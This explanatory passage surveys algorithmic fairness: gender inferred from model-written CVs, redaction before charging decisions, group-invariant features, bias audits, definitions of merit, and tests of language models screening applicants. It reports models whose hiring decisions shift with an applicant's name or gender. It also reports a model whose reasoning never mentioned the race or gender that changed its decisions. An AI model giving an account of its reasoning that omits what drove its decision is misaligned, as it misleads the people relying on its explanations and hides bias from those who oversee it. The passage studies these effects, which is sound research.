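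Removing the name from a CV may not hide the applicant's gender if a language model wrote the CV. Leininger and colleagues combined 30 anonymous German job profiles with 40 names and had several models write CVs from them. They then deleted the names and merged gendered job titles, such as the German words for salesman and saleswoman. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared could still predict whether the original name was male or female. It was right 83% of the time for ChatGPT's CVs, 88% for Gemini's and 67% for those of a small Qwen model. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. Since men and women had identical profiles, the models must have added this clue. An applicant can probably avoid this by leaving their name out of the prompt. The same classifier could barely distinguish CVs written for Turkish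 names from those written for German names.

Human writers seem to leave weaker traces. Alexander and colleagues studied 8,992 recommendation letters for an American medical training programme. A model identified the applicant's gender almost perfectly when pronouns were left in. After the researchers neutralised pronouns and other gendered words, the best model's accuracy fell to 63%, below the 69% it would have scored by guessing "man" every time. Its F1 score, averaged over men and women, was 0.58, so a little signal remained. The models were small or old, and a current one might find more.

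Models can also be confidently wrong about a writer's age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models tried to match three exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Three others did about as well as chance but reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. They mostly took the teenager's formal prose for an adult's. Lee chose the three answers because they defied stereotypes, so these figures aren't general accuracy rates. But they show how a model biased against an age group could penalise someone outside it.

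### Deleting the proxies

A program can still infer the trait after many of its proxies are deleted along with it. In the example of 101 details, a program that lost 50 of them would still guess the trait correctly about 93% of the time.

Deleting clues to gender also deletes information the employer needs. Alexander and colleagues blanked out the words most distinctive of letters about men or women, then retrained their models to predict gender. The deleted words included "leadership" and "research", which a hospital choosing doctors would presumably want to read about. Even so, the best model's F1 score fell only from 0.577 to 0.563. Llama 2 classified nearly everyone as a man, perhaps because the clues were gone, or perhaps just because the blanks made the letters too hard to learn from.

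### Redacting documents before anyone reads them

California is trying redaction on a large scale. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race removed. In a draft of the law, the California Legislature's *CA AB2778*, an ordinary review followed this blind one, so race was hidden from the prosecutor only at first. Guidelines from the California Attorney General (2024) let offices redact by hand or with software.

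At least half of the state's county prosecutors use a redaction tool called bc2. It relies on a language model because simpler programs struggle to tell the name Will from the verb, or a Black suspect from a black car. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), its developers tested it on 1,067 police reports from across the United States. Before redaction, 98.2% of the reports contained something the law requires offices to remove, and afterwards 3.3% did. An earlier version had missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

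Race can still be guessed after correct redaction. Walia and colleagues took pairs of arrested people from the same county, one white and one not, and measured how often a statistical model rated the non-white person as more likely to be non-white (random guessing would score 50%).

| Information available | Correct ranking of a pair |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| Report redacted as the law requires | 70% |
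| Report redacted as bc2 intends | 63% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

The tool does better than the law requires because it also removes addresses, neighbourhoods and hairstyles. In Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging*, the designers of an earlier version described its redaction as close to the theoretical limit. These newer figures suggest the tool still falls short of that limit, since basic facts alone give 53%. The figures also hold only if every redaction succeeds. A language model rated the clues, so the figures don't show how well an experienced prosecutor would guess.

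Some clues to race probably have to stay in a redacted case file. Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's exact words, even if the dialect suggests the victim's race, because the prosecutor needs an accurate record. They also say that prosecutors in a county where most defendants are Black might assume that every redacted defendant is Black, in which case redaction could lead them to treat all defendants equally badly.

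Blinding may also stop prosecutors from reducing racial disparities. *Justice without Sight?* cites the legal scholar Hannah Shaffer, who studied 336,000 cases in North Carolina and argues that some prosecutors deliberately use their discretion to do so. They would resemble the French employers who favoured minority applicants until anonymous CVs prevented it.

The more important question is whether redaction changes who gets charged. The researchers have completed a randomised trial to find out, called *Blind Justice*, but their September 2026 paper doesn't include the results.

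### Removing the group from a model's internal features

Another approach changes how the model processes the documents instead of editing them. A neural network turns an application into a long list of numbers, called internal features, and calculates a score from them. These features can reveal a lot about a person. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program given only a small sample of a Qwen model's internal numbers, and none of the text, estimated the ages of 300 invented authors with an average error of 6.6 years. Always guessing the median age gave an error of 11.3 years.

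To hide a person's group from a model, engineers often train a second program to guess the group from the model's features, and keep adjusting the model until those guesses fail. They hope that any score calculated from the cleaned features will be fair.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that the effect of hiding group membership from a model depends on what engineers mean by hiding it. Engineers could make the features look the same in both groups overall, or only among people with the same outcome, so that equally capable men and women look alike. Each version guarantees one fairness criterion but rules out others if base rates differ and the model's predictions are useful but imperfect.

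| Features look the same in both groups | Guarantees | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates, calibration within groups |
| Among people with the same outcome | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates, calibration within groups |

Making the features look the same in both groups can create a bias that wasn't there before. Suppose the groups are the same size, and an employer's tool selects exactly the 600 people in group A and the 400 in group B who would succeed. It makes no mistakes, so its error rates are equal. If the features have to look the same in both groups, the tool must select equal numbers from each. To fill 1,000 places, it has to reject at least 100 capable people in group A and accept at least 100 people in group B who would fail. A capable applicant in group A now has at most an 83% chance of being selected, while one in group B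 can still have a 100% chance.

Parikh and colleagues found the same problem in real data. These results come from a Dutch dataset from which they had removed some cases to make the base rates differ more.

| Training method | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates | Correct ranking of a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 points | 5 points | 90% |
| Group hidden overall | 1 point | 31 points | 71% |
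| Group hidden among people with the same outcome | 27 points | 3 points | 89% |

Hiding the group overall increased the error-rate gap in four of Parikh and colleagues' seven tests. In the other three, on COMPAS data and two kinds of chest X-ray diagnosis, the gap shrank. The theorem rules out equal error rates, but it doesn't imply that the gap must grow. None of the methods hid the group completely, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported good results because their methods had also left some group information behind.

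Hiding the group only among people with the same outcome did better in these tests, but it can conceal medical differences. If a disease tends to be more severe in women than in men, the model has to make women's severe cases look like men's milder ones. A doctor who sees the same score for a man and a woman could then underestimate how ill the woman is.

Either version can also break the blindness rule it seems to support, because a model may have to treat similar people differently depending on their group to make two different groups look alike. A model can satisfy the plain blindness rule even if its features reveal everyone's sex.

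Matsui Smola and Smola show that hiding the group in both ways at once makes the features useless whenever base rates differ. This is the earlier conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates, applied to features instead of scores. For example, if robotics club members are more common among capable applicants, the group with a larger share of capable applicants will also have a larger share of members, so membership is a clue to an applicant's group. Membership stops being a clue only if it is equally common among capable and weak applicants, but then it doesn't help predict who would be good at the job. The same is true of any combination of features, so a better training method can't avoid the problem.

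Partly hiding the group can still work. Matsui Smola and Smola tested three methods, and most of the resulting features lost much more predictive power than the theorem requires. Choosing separate thresholds for each group came close to the best possible result, but that requires information about each person's group. In one of Parikh and colleagues' tests, on credit data from Taiwan, hiding the group among people with the same outcome cut the error-rate gap from 8 points to 1 with no loss of accuracy. They recommend removing only the group information that a model doesn't need for accurate predictions. Researchers who want to reduce hiring bias inside a language model can also aim to remove only some of the group information.

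### Auditing a blind tool

To check whether a hiring tool treats women worse than men, someone usually has to know which applicants are women, but the person or program making the decision doesn't need to. California's prosecutors don't see race when they first review a case, but Walia and colleagues needed the recorded race of 1,445 arrested people to test how easily someone could guess it. An employer can similarly keep applicants' answers about sex and race in a file that its recruiters and hiring tool can't open. EU law allows some companies to process sensitive data to check for bias.

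If an organisation has no such file, an auditor can test the tool with invented applicants. Tan and colleagues made 40 versions of each CV with the same qualifications but different hobbies, languages and activities. Such a test can show whether the tool reacts to those clues, but not whether it makes more mistakes about real women than about real men.

Auditors can also estimate the missing trait. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that a neighbourhood contains 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. A person with that surname who lives there is three times as likely to be Black as white, so the estimated probability that they are Black is 75%.

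Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong answer about discrimination. Suppose a bank has 200 applicants, all Black or white. For 100 of them, the estimated chance of being Black is 80%, and for the other 100 it is 20%. The bank approves 54 people from the first hundred and 66 from the second. An auditor who weights each decision by these probabilities gets an approval rate of

(0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 66) / 100 = 56.4%

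for Black applicants and 63.6% for white applicants, a gap of about 7 points.

That is correct if the bank approves Black and white people within each hundred at the same rate. But suppose it approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants in both hundreds. It still approves 54 people from the first (40 Black and 14 white) and 66 from the second (10 Black and 56 white). The true gap is 20 points, but the auditor finds 7, as before. The probabilities are right in both cases, so the auditor can't tell the two banks apart without better information about who is Black.

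Real estimates contain errors. In Dasanaike's Florida sample, BISG correctly identified 87% of white voters but only 49% of Black voters. It also tends to misclassify minority residents of wealthier areas as white. An audit of lending could then exaggerate the racial gap, because it would count many well-off Black borrowers as white. Gemini 3 Flash identified 82% of the Black voters and made this kind of error less often, so language models' ability to infer race, which makes them hard to blind, could also help auditors.

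Most countries don't have the official statistics on surnames and race that BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, 2026) replaces those statistics with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and combines the lists with data on where each group lives.

An auditor can check any of these estimates by asking a random sample of applicants for their race. Walia and colleagues did something similar when they used a language model to search for missed redactions and corrected its results with a small hand-checked sample. But in a discrimination audit, the people who most expect unfair treatment may be the least willing to answer.

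## What a merit-based decision would require

An audit can show whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently, but not whether it picks the best people for the job. Many people think a fair tool should go by merit, which at a minimum means never preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified one. Few would object to that rule, but it is hard to apply, because employers rarely know who is more qualified and people disagree about what "qualified" means.

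### When the employer is still learning

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, give an exact version of the rule for an employer that doesn't yet know how to judge applicants. In each round, one person from each of several groups applies. The employer picks one of them and sees how that person performs, but never learns how the others would have done. An applicant's quality, q, is the average performance of people from that group with that application. If p is an applicant's chance of being picked, then for any two applicants i and j,

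p(i) > p(j) only if q(i) > q(j).

The employer must follow this rule in every round, with only a small chance, such as 5%, of ever breaking it. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out that ordinary learning programs sometimes break it by choosing a worse applicant over a better one, usually to learn more about a group they know little about.

An employer that follows the rule has to give two applicants the same chance of being hired until it is confident which of them is better. Suppose its past hires show that an applicant from group A has a 72% to 84% chance of succeeding in the job, one from group B has a 64% to 74% chance, and one from group C has a 55% to 66% chance. The ranges for A and B overlap, so those two applicants might be equally good and must have the same chance of being hired. The same is true of B and C. The employer therefore has to draw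 lots among all three, even though it is confident that the applicant from A is better than the one from C.

This makes learning slow. With k groups, an ordinary program needs a number of rounds proportional to k before it starts to choose well, while a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. Going from 2 groups to 10 multiplies the ordinary program's wait by 5 and the fair program's by 125. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair program can avoid the longer wait. The wait can be far longer still if success depends on a combination of facts, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past defaults. An employer that already knew everyone's quality could follow the rule without this delay.

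The rule doesn't require the program to select groups at equal rates or to ignore group membership. Joseph and colleagues expect the program to judge each group differently where that is more accurate. For example, a college might give less weight to the exam scores of wealthy applicants who had tutors.

### Ranking people within their own group

Applicants from different groups sometimes aren't directly comparable. A university department filling three posts, for example, might be choosing between researchers in fields with very different publishing habits. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (Kearns, Roth and Wu, 2017) defines quality as a person's true percentile within their own field, so someone better than 95% of one field outranks someone better than 90% of another. The department can only estimate these percentiles from this year's applicants, because the best candidate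 in a small field this year might be average in a normal year.

Kearns and colleagues consider three guarantees the department could offer:

- Nobody it rejects has a higher percentile than anybody it hires. This is impossible to promise without knowing the true percentiles.
- Among this year's candidates, a better one never has a lower chance than a worse one. To be sure of this, the department would have to choose entirely at random.
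- Averaged over all the pools of candidates that might have applied, a better one never has a lower chance. If each field has the same number of candidates, the department can achieve this by hiring those who rank highest in their field this year.

One proposal is to relax the guarantee about this year's candidates, so that a worse candidate can have a slightly higher chance of being hired than a better one. The department scores each candidate by rank, adds a small random amount to each score, and hires the candidates with the best results. With many candidates, the people it hires are almost as good as the best available.

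If an employer ranks men and women separately and takes the top tenth of each, it selects both at the same rate. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) applies this idea to hiring one person at a time, and its method also produces equal selection rates on average. Ranking within groups is therefore a reasonable measure of merit if the groups are equally good overall, or if nobody can compare them. Someone who thinks the groups differ will see it as just a way to equalize selection rates.

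### Two applicants with the same test score

Alice and Beth both score 110 on a hiring test. Alice's group averages 100 and Beth's averages 90. The test has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in scores within each group comes from real differences in ability and the rest from luck. The psychologist Truman Kelley worked out the best estimate in such cases in the 1920s:

estimated ability = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

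The estimate is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 100 = 106 for Alice and 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102 for Beth. Beth's estimate is lower because a score well above average is usually partly luck, and her score is further above her group's average than Alice's is. Which of them has more merit?

| Standard of merit | Alice | Beth | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 110 | 110 | Tie |
| Best estimate of ability | 106 | 102 | Alice |
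| Rank within own group | Top 25% | Top 9% | Beth |

(The ranks assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.)

The argument for using group averages is that they make the estimates more accurate. If the groups are the same size, the typical error falls from about 7.6 points to 7.3. An employer that ignores the averages and treats Alice and Beth as equal will find that people like Alice do better in the job. Joseph and colleagues' rule would let the employer choose Alice every time, because it defines quality as the average for people in the same group with the same application.

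The argument against using group averages is that Beth would need a score of nearly 117 to get the same estimate as Alice. This is unfair to people in Beth's group who have the same score, or the same ability, as people in Alice's. Suppose the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 106. Someone whose true ability is 106 has a 34% chance of being hired if she is in Alice's group and a 13% chance if she is in Beth's. If the employer ignored group averages and hired everyone who scored at least 110, the chance would be 34% in both groups. So a supporter of blindness can also appeal to merit, by arguing that equally able people should have equal chances.

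A lottery offers a compromise. Alice's estimate is higher, but there is a 35% chance that Beth is more able. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) proposes that an applicant's chance of a high rank should reflect the probability that they deserve it. In the strictest version, Beth would be ranked first 35% of the time. But someone still has to decide whether to use group averages when calculating Beth's probability, which would be 50% without them.

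A more reliable test makes the choice less important, because the gap between the two estimates is (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group averages. Averaging the results of two such tests raises the reliability to 0.75 and cuts the gap from 4 points to 2.5. With eight tests, the reliability is 0.92 and the gap is 0.8. But repeating a test only averages out luck, so if the questions put Beth's group at a disadvantage, eight tests will be just as unfair as one.

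### Choosing what to predict

The example assumes that everyone agrees on what ability is. An employer building a real tool must choose what it predicts, and that choice can matter more than the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes two applicants to a widget factory. Daryl is more skilled, faster and more careful than John, but the factory is full of people who are racist against Daryl's race, so Daryl would make fewer widgets there than John. A model trained to predict widgets per hour would recommend John.

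The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once wrote that if being Black helps a doctor do a job better, then it counts as merit. He later withdrew this, saying that a trait can be a good reason to choose someone without being a merit, as height is for a basketball player. On this later view, Daryl still has more merit even if John is the more profitable choice. Cases that depend on customers' reactions are harder. Most people would count a friendly manner, but not race, as a merit in a salesperson, but they may disagree about whether being female is a merit in a gynaecologist when a patient prefers a woman.

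In *Merit and Justice* (2000), the economist Amartya Sen complains that the idea of meritocracy is unclear. He argues that we call qualities merits because they lead to results we value, so merit depends on what a society wants. A medical school that wants more research will look for different students from one that wants more doctors in poor areas. If a society values equality, reducing inequality could become part of merit. Many defenders of merit would resist that last step. The philosopher George Sher, for example, argues that hiring by ability respects applicants as people whose actions can make a difference, a reason that doesn't depend on a society's other goals.

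Merit can also depend on who else gets hired. A firm with four salespeople may gain more from a decent accountant than from a brilliant fifth salesperson. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures a person's merit by how much they are expected to add to the group selected. An employer using this measure can't rank two applicants without knowing who else might be hired.

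The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool that chose patients for extra care. The tool didn't use race. It predicted each patient's costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white ones. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the hospital had enrolled Black and white patients at the same level of sickness, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

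Cost would be a defensible target for an insurer that wanted only to save money, but not for a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients. Checking whether the scores were calibrated to cost would not have revealed this problem.

### Records that repeat past discrimination

Even with the right target, the records may be biased. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) studied this using an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 American job openings. The researchers designed the CVs to show comparable skills and experience and differ only in age. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, which was evidence of discrimination.

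Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers. They then tried a common remedy, randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. At first this seemed to work. Among applicants whom employers had rejected, one model selected older people about 3 percentage points more often than younger ones.

That test treats every rejection as correct. If an employer turned down a good applicant for being 65, the test counts it as a mistake when the model selects that person. So the researchers estimated which decisions had depended most on age, and reversed them until employers' callback rates were equal. When judged against these corrected decisions, the same model's mistakes favoured younger applicants by about 4 points, and a neural network's did so by nearly 10. Deleting records had made the totals equal, but the models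 still learned to favour younger applicants from the records that remained.

When the researchers corrected the training data in the same way, the first model's gap fell from 4.2 points to 1.7, and its accuracy fell slightly. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because they used the same method to correct the training data and to judge the result. They also had no information about who would have done the job well. The finding that the usual test can be misleading is more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

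Most employers can't do this with their own records, because their real applicants differ in more than age. If 30-year-olds get more callbacks, the reason may be the employer's bias or the applicants' better qualifications.

### Tests that are less reliable for one group

Kelley's formula also applies when a test is less reliable for one group, but the results can be harsh. Patty and Penn give an example in which half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Of those who pass a test, 80% of the men are qualified but only 60% of the women, because the test is worse at identifying qualified women. An employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 2 from a bad one, so it needs at least a two-thirds chance that a candidate is qualified. It therefore hires every man who passes and no women.

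An employer that takes scores at face value makes the opposite mistake. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same bell curve of ability, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The test is typically off by 5 points for group A and 15 for group B, and the employer hires a tenth of all applicants.

| Rule | Group A hired | Group B hired | Average ability of those hired |
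|---|---|---|---|
| Highest test scores | 5% | 15% | 111.0 |
| Same share of each group | 10% | 10% | 112.7 |
| Best estimates, using the group | 15% | 5% | 113.3 |

Large errors produce more very high scores, so choosing by score alone favours lucky people from group B. Hiring the same share of each group improves the average quality of those hired. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that this always happens in a model like this one. An employer that knows how reliable the test is for each group can raise the average further, but able people in group B then lose out because the test measures them poorly. A better test for group B would help both them and the employer. To find out whether it needs one, the employer has to compare test scores with later performance separately for each group.

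### What happened to the people who were rejected

That comparison is incomplete because the employer knows only how the people it hired performed. Suppose 100 people from group B have the same CV, and 50 of them would succeed if hired. The employer hires 20 who impress its interviewers, and 16 of them succeed. A model trained only on the CVs and results will predict an 80% success rate for people from group B with this CV, when the true rate is 50%. The employer can also underestimate applicants. If it has never hired anyone from a certain college, it has no results to show that its low opinion of the college is wrong.

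Lenders can sometimes see whether people they rejected repaid a loan from another bank. Employers rarely have similar information, but they can hire a few applicants at random from just below the threshold and see how they do. The lottery that Joseph and colleagues require while an employer is unsure would also produce this information. Random hiring will lead to some bad hires, which a shop can probably tolerate but a hospital could not reasonably risk with surgeons.

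### Unequal chances to acquire merit

Defenders of merit often compare life to a race in which the fastest runner deserves the medal. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the winner has no moral claim to the medal if some runners had a head start. Most meritocrats therefore also want equal opportunity, which they would pursue through measures such as better public schools and inheritance taxes.

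A merit-based decision requires more than testing. *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* examines the Pendleton Act, which introduced exams for American federal jobs in the nineteenth century to replace hiring through connections. The exams brought in more people who were educated but lacked connections, and fewer people from poorer backgrounds.

An employer may need to know which applicants went to bad schools, even though it can't fix those schools. In *Meritocracy in the Face of Group Inequality*, Sethi and Somanathan (2018) assume that two groups have the same natural ability but unequal access to good schools. Their example can be worked through with 1,000 applicants for 100 places. In each group, 30% of people have high ability, but good schools are open to 30% of group A and only 10% of group B.

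| Ability and school | Grades | Job performance | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, good school | Best | Best | 45 | 15 |
| Low ability, good school | Second | Third | 105 | 35 |
| High ability, poor school | Third | Second | 105 | 135 |
| Low ability, poor school | Worst | Worst | 245 | 315 |

The employer sees only grades and group. To get the best performers, it should take the 60 people with the best grades, skip the 140 with the second-best, and fill the last 40 places from those with the third-best. But the people it skips have a reason to get lower grades on purpose, to look like the able people from poor schools. If they all do this, 79% of the people with third-best grades in group B have high ability, compared with 50% in group A. As long as this mixed pool still performs better than the people the employer used to skip, the employer should fill all 40 places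 from group B. Group B then gets 55 of the 100 places, although the employer cares only about performance.

Few real employers would openly prefer lower grades. In a later version of the paper, Sethi and Somanathan (2026) conclude more cautiously that the best selection is "not necessarily" blind. If the employer promises never to penalize higher grades, the benefit to the disadvantaged group can shrink or grow, depending on how many people the employer selects. *Meritocracy and Representation* (Sethi and Somanathan, 2023), their survey of the evidence, argues more broadly that past achievement reflects several traits, some of which matter more than others for future performance. A ban on considering race therefore stops a college from using race to identify the best students, as well as from favouring a group for the sake of diversity.

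Using group membership hurt Beth but helps group B here, because Beth's group has lower average ability, while Sethi and Somanathan assume that the groups have equal ability and unequal schooling.

### Do the records reflect real differences?

*On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that many disputes about fair algorithms come down to assumptions about how well data, such as test scores, represent the qualities that should matter, such as ability. It describes two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the data are roughly accurate, so a fair tool treats people with similar data similarly, even if this produces a gap between groups. Under "we're all equal", the groups are the same in the qualities that matter, so any gap in the data is a distortion that a fair tool should correct. A method designed for one worldview can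 be unfair if the other is true.

Measuring ability on the job can sometimes show whether the test is right about the groups or biased against one of them. Suppose the employer hires many people like Alice and Beth. If the test is right, people like Alice will average 106 and people like Beth 102. But if the groups are equally able and the test marks everyone in Beth's group down by 10 points, her 110 should have been 120. People like Beth will then average 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 100 = 112, more than people like Alice.

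This works only if the employer measures performance fairly. If supervisors also mark Beth's group down by 10 points, her 112 will look like 102, as if the test had been right. The employer needs a measure that doesn't share the test's bias, such as sales figures or anonymously graded work, though even sales figures will mislead if customers discriminate. Experiments with invented CVs can show that recruiters are biased, but not whether the real applicants are equally good. If a gap between two groups closes when both attend equally good schools, it probably didn't come from natural ability.

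Both worldviews can also be partly right, as in Sethi and Somanathan's example, where the groups have equal natural ability but unequal training. Grades then accurately reflect what people have learned but are a misleading guide to their potential. How much learned skill and potential each matter depends on what people are being selected for. A hospital hiring a surgeon for next week needs someone who can already operate, while a medical school has years to teach its students and so has more reason to look for potential.

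## How language models treat gender and race

A company that builds a hiring tool can say what outcome the tool predicts, whom it scores and where the threshold is. A company that builds a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can't do this because the same model may screen CVs for one user and suggest actors for a film to another. For most of the assistant's tasks, no later record shows whether the answer was right.

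Most of the fairness criteria are hard to apply to language models. Equal selection rates require a pool of applicants, equal error rates require a record of each person's actual outcome, and calibration requires a score. Blindness is much easier to test, because a researcher can change the trait in a request, send it again and compare the two answers.

But some questions have correct answers that depend on the trait. The American military draft applies only to men, so a gender-blind model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. These paired tests are easier to interpret in hiring, because few people think an applicant's first name should affect the result.

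### Changing only the name

Economists developed paired tests to study human employers. They send out CVs that differ only in whether the name is typical of Black or white Americans, and count the callbacks. In one study, 108 large American companies received about 83,000 such applications and called back applicants with white names 1.6 percentage points more often.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a similar design to test 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The model had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. Every model judged 24,024 pairs that differed in race, and 13 of them judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

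The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9 points. None of the newer models significantly favoured white names or men. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, and ten of the 12 that judged gender favoured women, although a few of the smallest gaps could be due to chance. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
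|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points for white names | 1.9 points for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.2 points for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 points for Black names | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

The largest gaps were 3.0 points for Black names, in Llama 3.1 8B, and 5.8 points for women, in Claude 3 Haiku.

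Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suspect that early models copied the bias in their training text, and that later training pushed models first towards favouring minorities and then towards neutrality. But they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after the later training. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, and several of the commercial models were small, cheap versions, so the best current models may behave differently.

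A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.1%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3 percentage points. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs.

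Someone who wants equal selection rates can ignore the pairs that cancel out. But each of those pairs still violates the plain blindness rule, because changing the name changed who got the interview. Some of these changes may have little to do with race, since any two names also differ in other ways.

### How the details of the job change the result

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points. In earlier tests, telling a model not to discriminate had removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with simple prompts, some of which used real CVs from information technology. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

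The gaps came back even though the models still had instructions not to discriminate. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when given details about Meta. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks thought Meta's language about diversity might be causing the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size.

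Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's race or gender was different, but its reasoning never mentioned these traits.

Language models can show racial bias even when CVs have no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous CVs. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but a correction aimed only at race removed most of the gap.

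### Editing the model's internal features

That correction changes the model's internal features, the numbers it calculates while reading a CV:

1. Give the model many short texts about Black people and about white people, and average its features for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction in the space of features that is associated with race.
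3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a new CV, move its features to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

If v is the list of features, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint, the new features are

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

For example, if texts about Black people average 4 along this direction and texts about white people average −2, the correction sets every applicant's value to 1. Karvonen and Marks do the same for gender and repeat the correction at every layer of the model.

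They tried this on four models with public internals. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5 points. The edit lowered two models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point, but it lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by 3.7 points. Employers can't use this method on a commercial model unless the developer gives them access to its internals.

The edit makes a model blind, so the model has the usual drawbacks, such as underrating Black students from a school that marks them down. A paired test can't reveal these drawbacks, because it treats both applicants as equally qualified.

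### Why studies find bias in different directions

Language models can favour women in one decision and disadvantage them in another, so studies of different decisions can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar paid to a man. Testing only hiring or only pay would miss one of these biases.

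The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Gao and colleagues gave their models the employer's name and the job title, but no description of the company's culture or limit on how many applicants to accept. That may be why they found smaller gaps than Karvonen and Marks did.

The direction can also depend on whether a model identifies a question as being about race. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested this by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They wrote 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of stereotypes. Some asked the model directly whether "black" goes with a revolver and "white" with a wallet. Others just asked it to match the words.

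| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random matching would give 50%, so alignment made stereotyped answers to indirect questions more common. But when the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time. This fits the hiring tests, in which names make race fairly obvious and newer models tend to favour Black applicants.

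Sun and colleagues examined the internal features of a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, and found that the aligned model mostly treated "black" and "white" as colours. They argue that this is why it didn't apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. When they inserted features from a text that was clearly about race, stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by hiding race from a model, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by making race more obvious. These findings are compatible because the hiring models were reacting to a trait they had detected, whereas Llama seems to have failed to detect that race might be relevant.

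Sun and colleagues compare this to people who avoid noticing race and so overlook their own prejudice. The comparison may go too far, because if the model reads "black" as a colour, it might match it with a revolver because many revolvers are black. When the prompt specified that the words were colours, the figure barely changed, at 93.6%. The word-matching test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black person.

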